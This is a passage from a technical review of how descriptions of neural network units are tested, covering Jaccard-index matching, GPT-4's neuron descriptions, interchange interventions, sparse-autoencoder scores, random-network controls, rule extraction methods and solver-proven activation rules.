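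Methods that label units with concepts have the same limitation. They return the best-scoring concept on their list even if none describes the unit, and Yan and colleagues' guarantee covers only how that concept compares with the others on the list. If the list for the X-ray unit includes "opacity" but not "marking", "opacity" may well score best, and the guarantee would then hold even though the label is wrong. Adding "marking" to the list would correct the label, because "marking" has a Jaccard index of 1.

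A complete list of candidates is not enough if the dataset doesn't separate them. If opacity and marking agree on 95% of images, the chance that they agree on all 275 images in a random sample is less than one in a million. If they agree on 99.9%, the chance is 0.999²⁷⁵ ≈ 0.76. In about three out of four such samples, the two rules would have exactly the same support, and the method would have to choose between them arbitrarily. A larger sample would help, but adding a few images that have only one of the two properties would be much more efficient.

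Huang and colleagues give an example in which a rare case hides a wrong description. A unit in a language model is active only for "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". An earlier project had GPT-4 write descriptions of this kind for 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It scored each description on ten texts, five with the unit's highest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share q of all texts does, the probability of this is

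1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%, so the description would nearly always get a perfect score.

The Jaccard index on a large collection of ordinary texts would not clearly reveal the mistake either. If 1% of texts contain "2000", 0.1% contain "2001" and none contain both, the index is 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91. On a test set with equal numbers of texts containing each year, it would be 0.5. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well the description predicts the unit on ordinary text, while the second shows that half of the description is wrong.

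Huang and colleagues constructed test sets of the second kind for 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions. For each, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the unit and checked whether these fit the description. On average, the unit was active for 64% of the examples that fit its description, and the description covered only 50% of the examples that activated the unit. One unit described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

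These descriptions had all scored at least 0.8 in the original project, so a high score on a small sample was a poor guide to whether they held for the other text they describe. The new test sets are also biased, because rare phrases count as much as common ones. They can test whether a description is true in general, but they may underestimate how well it predicts the unit's behavior on ordinary text.

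An advantage of mined rules such as "the dementia rating is between 1 and 10" is that their support is exact, whereas Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Putting a rule into words reintroduces vagueness. "The weight of 'target' is between 0.08 and 0.13" is exact, but calling "target" a business term is an interpretation that the Jaccard index doesn't test.

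### Does a close match explain a unit?

Mihelčić and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that in the redescriptions of the dementia network, the activations and the clinical values occur together in "over 60% to close to 80%" of the patients for whom at least one rule is true. They consider this "a solid explanation of the function of the chosen neurons" and say something similar is true of the business rules. They also write that the redescription of the digit 1, with an index of 0.95, proves that groups of units in three networks have identical functions.

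Some evidence supports this view. The matches are far too close to be coincidences, and they reflect something the networks learned in training. In a separate experiment, Mihelčić and colleagues compared ten pairs of trained networks with ten pairs of untrained ones on each of three datasets. They counted the units in each pair that they could describe with redescriptions whose index was at least 0.8. The trained pairs had significantly more such units on all three datasets. The p-values were all below 10⁻⁴, which is about what the test would give if every trained pair had more described units than every untrained pair.

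But the experiment doesn't show what the matched units contribute. In the network where only v affects the output, u also matches x because of its input from earlier in the network. The Jaccard index is also symmetric, since J(A, B) = J(B, A). An explanation of a unit is directional because the property causes the activation, which then influences the output. A symmetric measure can't distinguish this from a case where the property and the activation have a common cause.

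Activity on the same images also doesn't prove that units have the same function. Suppose one unit responds to a single vertical stroke and another responds to images with very little ink. Among handwritten digits, both might be active almost only for the digit 1, but on a blank image only the second would be active. The redescription of the digit 1 shows that the three groups of units are nearly interchangeable as detectors on these images, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that they have the same function.

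For the units in these examples, part of the missing evidence would be cheap to obtain. They come from the last hidden layer, where each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the activations:

score of class k = w₁ₖa₁ + w₂ₖa₂ + … + wₙₖaₙ + constant

Changing the activation aᵢ by Δ while holding the other activations fixed changes the score for diagnosis k by exactly wᵢₖ × Δ. If unit 21's weight to "Alzheimer's disease" were large compared with its weights to the other diagnoses, that would support the claim that the network uses the unit to detect the disease. A weight close to the others would count against the claim, because the unit would then shift all the scores by similar amounts. The weights can't show which property of the patient the unit responds to, so the rule could still have the wrong name.

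Faithfulness to the network doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict a class, as long as the correlation lasts. A doctor who predicts pneumonia from opacity can test the rule on labelled patients without knowing whether some network also uses opacity. An archive could likewise use the business-news rule to label articles without knowing why it works.

It is hard to know how long the correlation will last. If the rule depends on links and Reuters changes its page format so that new articles no longer contain "aspx", the rule would stop making predictions and archivists would notice quickly. If Reuters instead adds the same links to many technology stories, the rule might label those as business news, and nobody would notice without checking the articles. An archivist would have reason to watch for these changes only if they knew that the words come from links and are not business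 vocabulary.

The reply also fails when the aim is to predict or repair the network. At the second hospital, the opacity rule still predicts pneumonia perfectly, but it agrees with the network's output on only half of the images. An engineer who trusts the description might try to improve the network by training it on more images of opacity from the first hospital. But the marking agrees with the opacity in 95% of images there, so this training would do little to reduce the network's reliance on the marking. The engineer would need images in which the marking and the opacity disagree.

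## What happens when descriptions are tested by intervention?

The outgoing weights of a unit in the last hidden layer show how its activation affects each class. A unit in an earlier layer affects the output through all the layers after it, so the simplest test is to change its activation while the network runs. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of units in a language model this way. Units chosen by their descriptions mostly had no more influence on the output than random units, while units chosen by how closely their activations tracked a concept had much more. The second result is more encouraging for mined rules.

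### Ablation and interchange on one prompt

Suppose a language model always completes "The year after Y is" correctly, so that "The year after 2023 is" gives "2024". An analyst has described one of its hidden units as "years" and wants to know whether the model uses the unit for this task. The activations in this example are made up.

Ablation means switching the unit off:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the unit's activation at "2023" (0.4) and the output ("2024").
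2. Run the model again, but hold the activation at zero.
3. Compare the two outputs.

If the output changes, it depended on the unit's activation for this prompt. That doesn't show that the unit represents the year. The unit might help with the grammar of the sentence, or its activation might never be zero in ordinary text, so that setting it to zero disrupts the later layers.

If the output stays the same when a unit is ablated, the unit may still contribute to it, as in the earlier network where either u or v is enough. An analyst can detect some of this redundancy by recording the scores as well as the output. Suppose the model's score for "2024" is 5 points above the score for the next-best word, and two units contribute 3 points each. Removing one unit shrinks the lead to 2 points, but the output is still "2024". Removing both puts "2024" 1 point behind, and the output changes. Ablating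 units in groups also helps, but the number of groups grows quickly. The 24 units in the last hidden layer of the dementia network form 276 pairs and more than 16 million groups of any size.

Setting a unit to zero is also a poor test of a rule about an activation range. Unit 9 in the dementia network has activations between 0 and 0.485 for patients with a dementia rating from 1 to 10, and higher activations for many healthy patients. Because zero lies inside the range for impaired patients, ablating the unit would hardly change its activation for them, and it would move a healthy patient's activation into that range.

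An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it uses an activation from another input. Huang and colleagues call the prompt that supplies the activation the source and the prompt that receives it the base:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the unit's activation at the year, say 1.8.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the unit's activation at the year with 1.8. Let the model compute everything after it as usual.
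3. Read the output.

If the output is "2001", the unit carried the year to the output. If it is still "2024", the swap had no visible effect. Any other word means that the unit influences the output, but not in the way the description suggests. The full claim is that, for every pair of prompts in the test,

output(base prompt with the source's activation) = output(source prompt)

The model has to solve the task perfectly without any intervention. Otherwise, a wrong output could be the model's ordinary mistake.

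This test is demanding because a single unit passes only if its activation differs from year to year and it determines the output by itself. If a unit's activation is 1.8 for every year and 0 for every other word, swapping its activation between two years changes nothing, even if the model needs the unit to recognise years. A source prompt with another word in place of the year, such as "college", would at least change the unit's activation.

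Redundant units also complicate these tests. If ten units all carry the year, replacing the activation of one leaves nine that still indicate 2023. A failed swap of one unit is therefore weak evidence against its description, while a failed swap of all the units with that description is much stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues consider success on even one task strong evidence for a description, but each failed task only reduces confidence in it, because the unit might matter for some other task.

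### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues drew their 300 descriptions from 2023 at random from about 1,700 that originally scored at least 0.8. The score is the correlation between the unit's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description.

The observational test gave the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier. Together they give an average F1 score of 0.56. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

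F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A single description with an F1 score of 0.56 would have a Jaccard index of 0.56 / (2 − 0.56) ≈ 0.39. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with randomly chosen units, the average F1 score was zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contain information about their units.

Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between the original score and the F1 score was −0.1, so the original score did not help identify the most accurate ones. It might still separate good descriptions from bad ones across the whole collection, because all 300 had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

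Huang and colleagues also tested groups of units with similar descriptions. They trained a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the units' activations to predict whether a text fits the description. The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Number of units | Units with the most similar descriptions | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

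With 16 units, the descriptions hardly matter. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a sample of that size already contains most of the relevant units. The strong result for random units also suggests that information about a concept is spread widely over the layer. In that case, we would expect removing any single unit to have little effect on the model.

The interventions tested common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. Each concept had two tasks. For example, one task is to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", another is to complete "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played", and a third is to convert 2 miles to 3.2 kilometres. In each intervention, the activations of many units were replaced at once with those from a source prompt. The test measured how often the output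 became the one expected for the source prompt.

They chose the units in three ways:

- by how confident GPT-4's score was that the concept describes the unit
- by how strongly the unit's activation correlated with the concept, being high on words that express it and low on the other words in the test inputs
- at random

For each method, they increased the share of units swapped in steps from 1% to 100%. Units chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as random units on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random units but far worse than units chosen by the correlation. Someone using the descriptions to decide which parts of the model to edit would usually do about as well by picking units at random.

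The units with the highest correlations had much stronger effects on every task. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of units produced 80% of the effect of swapping all of them. That 20% is still hundreds of units, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single unit changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. In the middle and later layers, swapping a whole layer had no effect unless several consecutive layers were swapped together.

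This result matters for mined rules because the correlation, much like a Jaccard index, measures how well the activation tracks a property. It suggests that the poor result for GPT-4's descriptions is partly due to the descriptions themselves, and that a close match can help find units that matter. But the match identified influential groups of units, not individual ones, and it worked best in the first layer, where the units are still close to the words of the prompt. The correlation also had the advantage of coming from the same kind of inputs as the test. A rule mined from business news would lack that advantage when used to predict how the network treats sports articles.

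Huang and colleagues prefer descriptions in a formal language to ones in natural language, because more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". They also expect groups of units to be more informative than single ones. Both views favour the mined approach, since ExItNeRdoM's rules are exact and can combine several units. However, nobody has reported an interchange intervention on the units in its published redescriptions.

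### Editing the input instead of the unit

Mu and Andreas provide more encouraging evidence. They used a unit's description and outgoing weights to predict how editing an input would change the output, then made the edit. They call the edited inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples because most involve inserting a word or a piece of another image.

In the scene classifier, a unit that responds to non-blue water has a large weight towards the class "swimming hole". Its description implies that blue water should deactivate it and make "swimming hole" less likely. When Mu and Andreas made the water in such a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room".

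The same approach worked on the network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Unit 39 is active when the second sentence contains "nobody", and its weights favour the answer "contradiction". Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The first sentence doesn't establish whether this is true, so the correct answer is "neutral", but the network answered "contradiction".

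These units are in the last hidden layer, so we can calculate what ablation would do to the scores. Unit 15 responds to words such as "sitting" in the second sentence. Its weight is 0.086 for "contradiction", −0.083 for "entailment" and −0.059 for "neutral". For one published pair of sentences, about a person walking through an airport and a woman who sits in a lobby, its activation is 30.68. Setting it to zero would lower the score for "contradiction" relative to "entailment" by

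30.68 × (0.086 + 0.083) ≈ 5.2

The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the odds of "contradiction" against "entailment" would fall by a factor of e^5.2, or about 180. This is a large effect for one of 1,024 units. The prediction might still not change if the other units put "contradiction" far enough ahead.

A successful edit shows that a property of the input affects the output, but not that the effect passes through the described unit, because an edit changes many activations at once. Making the water blue also changed the prediction in several other networks, which don't contain this unit. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the training images are biased, and any network trained on them could learn to rely on the colour of the water. The igloo had no such effect on the other networks, so the cause is probably specific to the one they studied.

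To help identify the unit's part in the effect, an analyst could run the network on the edited image again while holding the unit at its activation for the original image. If the prediction returns to "swimming hole", the change in this unit was necessary for the edit to change the prediction. If it stays at "grotto", the change in the other activations was enough.

It is also hard to tell how often such edits work, because Mu and Andreas chose examples with spurious or unrelated concepts and don't give an overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted images, very small ones usually had no effect. Otherwise, the igloo worked quite reliably, but a cradle meant to change the prediction from street to fire escape was less reliable. They warn against treating descriptions of units as proof of cause and effect.

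### Do the units with the clearest descriptions matter most?

The network may not need a unit that is active almost only for automobiles in order to recognise them, because the layer may contain many such units. A less selective unit that is active for all vehicles could be harder to replace.

Mu and Andreas tested whether clearer descriptions go with better performance by measuring the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each unit. In the scene classifier, the network was more accurate on images that activated units with a higher IoU (r = 0.31). In the sentence network, the correlation was negative (r = −0.60). Their explanation is that a short formula can describe a scene unit that has learned something useful about objects, but can describe a sentence unit only if the unit relies on a crude shortcut, such as the presence of "nobody".

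These correlations don't measure what the units contribute. A unit that responds to swimming pools could have a high IoU and be active on images that are easy to classify anyway, so ablating it might not affect accuracy. To find out whether selective units matter more than others, a researcher would have to ablate equal-sized groups of each and compare the loss in accuracy for the class in question.

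### Newer scores and sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, many researchers have moved from describing individual units to describing the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. If x is the list of a layer's activations, the autoencoder computes

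h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)  and  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the original activations, and the second keeps most entries of h at or near zero. Each entry of h, called a feature or latent, is a number computed from the input, so an analyst can describe it, match it with a rule or intervene on it as they would with an ordinary unit.

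The usual score for descriptions of these features resembles the original GPT-4 score but is based on yes-or-no predictions. One language model writes a description from examples that activate the feature. A language model then uses only the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the model that writes the description sees 40 activating examples, four from each of ten activation levels, so it can't rely on only the strongest ones. This addresses one weakness of the older descriptions. The scoring uses 50 activating and 50 non-activating examples. Features from transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, scored higher than features from sparse autoencoders.

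Rare errors can still go unnoticed. A random sample of 50 non-activating texts has about a 5% chance of exposing the "2001" mistake from the earlier example, compared with 0.5% for a sample of five. Even if it does, the mistake would usually lower the score by only one hundredth.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores for ordinary units instead of autoencoder features. It changes the language model so that only a few units can be active at a time. GPT-4o mini described 100 randomly chosen units and then classified 20 new examples for each, half of which activated the unit. The average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.565 for a small dense one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An equally wide dense model reached 0.667, so the sparse model's extra width explains only part of the improvement. The descriptions of the sparse units are probably a real advance, because these units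 were chosen at random, whereas Huang and colleagues tested some of the best-scored 0.6%.

A description with an accuracy of 0.866 on a balanced test can still be a poor local classifier when the unit is rarely active. Suppose the description is wrong equally often about activating and silent examples, and the unit is active on 1% of ordinary text. Among 100,000 examples, the description would pick out 866 of the 1,000 that activate the unit, but also about 13,300 that don't, so its precision would be about 6%.

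All these scores measure how well a description predicts activations without changing any of them, so they can't show whether the model uses the concept. A common intervention for testing autoencoders replaces a layer's activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and measures how much the model's loss at predicting text increases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, divide this increase by the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. If the two increases were 0.2 and 5, the ratio would be 0.04, so the reconstruction would preserve most of the information that later layers use. But the intervention tests all the features together and doesn't use their descriptions, so shuffling the descriptions among the features wouldn't change the ratio.

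Removing one feature at a time, as in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, comes closer to testing a description. A full test would use the description to predict which outputs will change, then check that the intervention changes those outputs and no others.

### Sanity checks for the scores

A reliable score should fall when a description gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two tests of this for 18 scores. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels, which makes it too broad.

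Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 images, and these are the only images of pets, so "pet" describes the unit perfectly. The table shows what happens if we remove five of the labels or add ten wrong ones.

| Score | All labels correct | Five labels missing | Ten extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
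| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't reveal missing labels, and recall can't reveal extra ones. Accuracy falls in both cases, but too little to notice. The F1 score and the Jaccard index fall clearly in both, and are two of only five scores that passed in the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues. The other three are the ordinary correlation coefficient, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all activation thresholds.

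A score that passes the checks on a full dataset can fail them on a biased sample. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fails when the sample combines the highest activations with random inputs, as the sample for the original GPT-4 score does.

This supports using the Jaccard index to mine rules, but Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing the tests necessary, not sufficient, for a reliable score. Their framework also covers only descriptions of which inputs activate a unit, so a score can pass both tests without measuring the unit's effect on the output.

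### Controls with untrained networks

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Comparing the trained network with one with random weights tests for this. If both get the same scores, the scores aren't evidence that training produced the described concepts.

Heap and colleagues made this comparison on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on several randomised versions. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They replaced either all the weights or all except those in the tables that turn words into vectors and back.

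Heap and colleagues then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions. In this version of the test, the judge sees texts with certain words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. The scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower for the smallest, so the paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Heap and colleagues themselves limit the claim to certain conditions.

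Another control shows that these scores depend on each word having a consistent representation. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. A randomised model still represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active for, say, "Wednesday". The description "the word Wednesday" is then accurate, although the model has learned nothing about days.

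A short calculation shows why random weights preserve such features. Suppose an input vector x combines a few features z out of many possible ones, so that x = Dz plus noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = WDz plus altered noise, so the same few features are still present, but in new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which Heap and colleagues studied in small simulations. They found some evidence that random networks can make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results for Pythia.

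A different measure did separate the trained models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its total activation is distributed over different words, and took the entropy of this distribution:

H = −Σ p(word) × log₂ p(word)

The entropy of a feature's activation over words is 0 bits if the feature is active for a single word and 3 bits if it is equally active for eight. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In randomised models, features stayed tied to one or a few words. But high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept, because the control with inconsistent word vectors also had high entropy.

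Mihelčić and colleagues got a clearer result from their own control, the experiment with ten trained and ten untrained pairs of networks. They could describe significantly more units in the trained pairs. They also compared the number of individually described units with CKA and SVCCA, two standard measures of how similar the activations of two layers are. The correlation was significant with SVCCA on all three datasets and with CKA on all but the object images (p = 0.16). They published only p-values for these correlations.

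The two studies don't contradict each other, because they test different things:

| Control | What it compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pairs of networks (Mihelčić and colleagues) | How many units have a close match in a second network | Whether training on the same task gives networks similar units |
| Randomised language models (Heap and colleagues) | How well descriptions predict the features of one network | Whether a high score requires a trained network |
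| Inconsistent word vectors (Heap and colleagues) | The same scores with and without a stable representation of each word | Whether the scores depend on the identity of words |
| Random units (Huang and colleagues) | The effect of swapping described units and random ones | Whether a description helps to find units that influence the output |

Only the last of these controls involves the effect of particular units on the output. The comparison by Mihelčić and colleagues also doesn't cover the rules a clinic would be most likely to reuse. It relates networks to each other, whereas the rule for unit 9 relates one network to a table of clinical data. Training on the same diagnoses gives two networks a reason to develop similar units that two random networks lack. But a single random network can still have units that track a dementia rating, because some random weighted sums of a patient's measurements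 will correlate with it.

A suitable control for the dementia data would be easy to run. Someone could give the network many sets of random weights and, for each set, record its activations for the same 275 patients and mine them against the same clinical table. La Rosa and colleagues identified their default formulas in a similar way. If untrained units often reached a Jaccard index of 0.828, unit 9's score would not be evidence that the network had learned to detect impairment. If they rarely scored that high, training would be the likely reason for the match, and an interchange between healthy and impaired patients could then test whether the diagnosis depends on unit 9.

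## Can a set of rules stand in for the network?

A single mined rule covers only some inputs. To replace the dementia network, a clinic would need a set of rules that gives the same diagnosis as the network for every patient. Researchers have worked on this task, called rule extraction, since the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023).

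### Extracting rules with and without the hidden layers

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs, record the outputs and train a rule learner, such as a decision tree, to predict those outputs from the inputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces this approach to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 described rule extraction as learning the function that the network computes. The approach works for any kind of model but does not use the hidden units.

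Decompositional methods extract rules using the network's hidden layers. DeepRED, one of the few that can handle several hidden layers, starts at the output. It finds rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer, replaces each condition in them with rules about the layer before, and continues until only conditions on the input remain. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) points out that this can take exponential time. For example, if a rule has five conditions and each can be replaced by any of four rules about the previous layer, writing out every combination gives 4⁵ = 1,024 rules. The conditions in those rules must then be replaced with rules about the layer before that.

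Their own method, ECLAIRE, replaces all the conditions of a rule at once. Applied to the dementia network, it would work like this:

1. Run the network on the training patients and record the activations of every hidden layer and the predicted diagnosis.
2. For each hidden layer, train a decision tree to predict the diagnosis from the activations. One of its rules might be "if unit 21 is above 1.4 and unit 2 is above 5.25, predict Alzheimer's disease".
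3. Mark which patients satisfy these two conditions, and train another tree to predict the mark from the clinical measurements.
4. Turn each path that ends in "satisfied" into an input rule for Alzheimer's disease.
5. Collect the input rules from all layers and let them vote, with a default diagnosis for patients whom no rule covers.

Step 3 resembles the search in ExItNeRdoM, since both use trees to find input rules that match an activation rule. But ECLAIRE chooses its activation rules by how well they predict the network's output. It also handles each hidden layer separately, so its rules don't follow the network's computation from one layer to the next.

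Some older methods changed the network before extracting rules from it. *NeuroRule* (1995) repeatedly removes connections with small weights and retrains the network until accuracy falls too far. It then extracts rules from what is left, so the rules describe a smaller network than the original.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A rule set's accuracy is measured against the true labels, and its fidelity against the network's outputs. The two can differ widely, as with the earlier X-ray network, which relies on the hospital marking instead of lung opacity, the true sign of pneumonia. The marking and lung opacity agree in 95% of images at the first hospital and in 50% at the second.

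| Rule set | Accuracy, first hospital | Fidelity, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | Fidelity, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict pneumonia if there is opacity, otherwise none | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| Predict pneumonia if there is a marking, otherwise none | 95% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Fidelity and accuracy can't differ by any amount, though. If the network has accuracy a and the rule set has fidelity f, the rule set is right whenever the network is right and the two agree. It is wrong whenever the network is wrong and they agree, or the network is right and they disagree. It follows that

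a + f − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rule set ≤ 1 − |a − f|

In the toy table of ten patients, the network has an accuracy of 0.8 and the memory rule has a fidelity of 0.7, so the rule's accuracy must be between 0.5 and 0.9. Its actual accuracy is 0.9.

When fidelity is 1, both limits equal a. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that reaches this fidelity by converting the whole network into a list of rules, which therefore has exactly the network's accuracy. The full list can be too long to read. A shorter list loses some fidelity, but the first few rules account for most of the fidelity.

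### The comparison with redescriptions

Mihelčić and colleagues compared their redescriptions with five rule-extraction methods on two small networks with two hidden layers each. One network predicts five diagnoses from the dementia data, and the other separates two classes in the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn. The table shows the average fidelity and its variation between folds. REM-D is a faster version of DeepRED, and the pedagogical method is a decision tree trained on the network's predictions.

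| Method | Dementia data | Breast-cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Redescriptions | 0.431 ± 0.091 | 0.967 ± 0.010 |
| Redescriptions without first-layer rules | 0.481 ± 0.093 | not reported |
| Redescriptions mined with the predicted class as an extra table | not reported | 0.977 ± 0.010 |
| Single rules from ExItNeRdoM | 0.464 ± 0.072 | 0.877 ± 0.040 |
| ECLAIRE | 0.559 ± 0.063 | 0.896 ± 0.030 |
| REM-D | 0.451 ± 0.036 | 0.898 ± 0.021 |
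| DeepRED | 0.448 ± 0.029 | 0.898 ± 0.021 |
| Pedagogical | 0.440 ± 0.082 | 0.896 ± 0.033 |
| REM-T | 0.362 ± 0.068 | 0.868 ± 0.032 |

None of these rule sets could replace the dementia network. Even ECLAIRE's rules disagree with it for 44% of patients. One reason the redescriptions fail is that the researchers had to accept any whose precision for the predicted diagnosis was at least 0.5, because a stricter threshold would have left some training patients without a description. For breast cancer, they could set the threshold at 0.9.

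ECLAIRE does best on the dementia data, by 0.078, and redescriptions do best on the breast-cancer data, by 0.079. Mihelčić and colleagues found no significant differences on the dementia data and reported no test for the breast-cancer data. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors on the dementia data and 7.6 on the breast-cancer data. This calculation is rough because the folds share training data, but the breast-cancer lead is unlikely to be noise.

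The comparison is still unfair, because the redescriptions contain rules about the clinical data, both hidden layers and the output layer, while ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED had to predict the output from the input alone. In the published example for Alzheimer's disease, one rule is that the output unit for the disease is not between 0 and 0.09. Checking this rule requires running the network to the end, which already gives its diagnosis. The score of 0.977 therefore shows that redescriptions can summarise the network's behaviour closely, but not that they could replace it. ExItNeRdoM's single rules scored 0.877 on the same data, slightly below four of the five other methods.

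On the dementia data, fidelity rose from 0.431 to 0.481 when Mihelčić and colleagues dropped the rules about the first hidden layer. They call this a significant improvement, although it is small compared with the variation between folds. The dropped rules were very complex. The one for Alzheimer's disease has four alternatives with 24 activation ranges in total.

The network needs its first hidden layer, because all its information about a patient passes through that layer. If the dropped rules had captured what the layer contributes, removing them should not have made the description better at predicting the output. The rules may have fitted the training patients too closely, or the layer may spread its information over so many units that a few ranges can't capture it. A simpler explanation is that dropping a rule can only increase the number of patients a redescription covers, since it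 is true of a patient only if all its rules are. In any of these cases, the shorter description matches the output better but leaves out more of the computation.

### Proving an activation rule

Fidelity on a test set can't rule out a rare input on which a rule and the network disagree. For some activation rules, a proof can. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, mine rules that state which units are on (above zero) and which are off. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers with two units each, and two classes:

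a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  and  b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b)  and  d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

score of class 1 = c − d  and  score of class 2 = d − c

They run it on five inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Unit a | Unit b | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | on | off | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | on | on | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | off | on | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | on | on | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | on | off | 1 |

A decision tree trained on this table finds the rule "if a is on and b is off, the class is 1". Only two inputs in the table support the rule, but we can prove it for every input where a is on and b is off, meaning x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. For these inputs b's activation is zero, so c = ReLU(0.5a) and d = ReLU(−0.5a). Since a is above zero, c is 0.5a and d is zero. Class 1 then scores 0.5a and class 2 scores −0.5a, so the network predicts class 1.

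For larger networks, a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule but that the network puts in a different class. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule is proven. The search is easy when the rule fixes whether each unit is on or off, because the network is then linear. Each unit the rule doesn't fix can double the number of cases to check.

Gopinath and colleagues try to prove the rules that have no exceptions in the data, starting with those that have the largest support. If a proof fails, they add a condition to the rule for every unit in the layer whose state was the same across all supporting inputs. If that fails too, they fix every unit in the layer to its state for a single input, and they discard the rule if this version also fails.

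They tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One mined rule about the fifth layer was true for about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs, all of them "clear of conflict". They had to strengthen the rule twice before they could prove it, and the proof then took less than five minutes. Using the rule as a step towards proving a safety property required them to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units, but it cut the time for that property from 31 minutes to seven.

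They also derived input rules from proven patterns. In one of them, the network always advises "clear of conflict" under these conditions:

- The distance is between 39,688 and 60,760.
- The intruder's direction is between 1.57 and 1.59 radians.
- The intruder's heading is −3.14 radians.
- The drone's speed is between 491 and 1,176.
- The intruder's speed is between 242 and 382.

Applying this rule doesn't require running the network, and within these limits the rule is guaranteed to match it. But the limits allow only a single heading value and a range of directions about one degree wide.

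Proven rules vary widely in how many inputs they cover. In a small digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten units, one rule for the digit 6 fixes 11 units and covers 3,904 training images, while a rule for the digit 9 fixes all 100 units and covers one image.

### Ranges, larger networks and the limits of proof

*Prophecy* presents a newer version of this method that also handles activation ranges. Its main example is a digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and ten units. A rule for the digit 5 covers 4,332 training images and has no exceptions on the held-out images. The solver proved it in 15 seconds.

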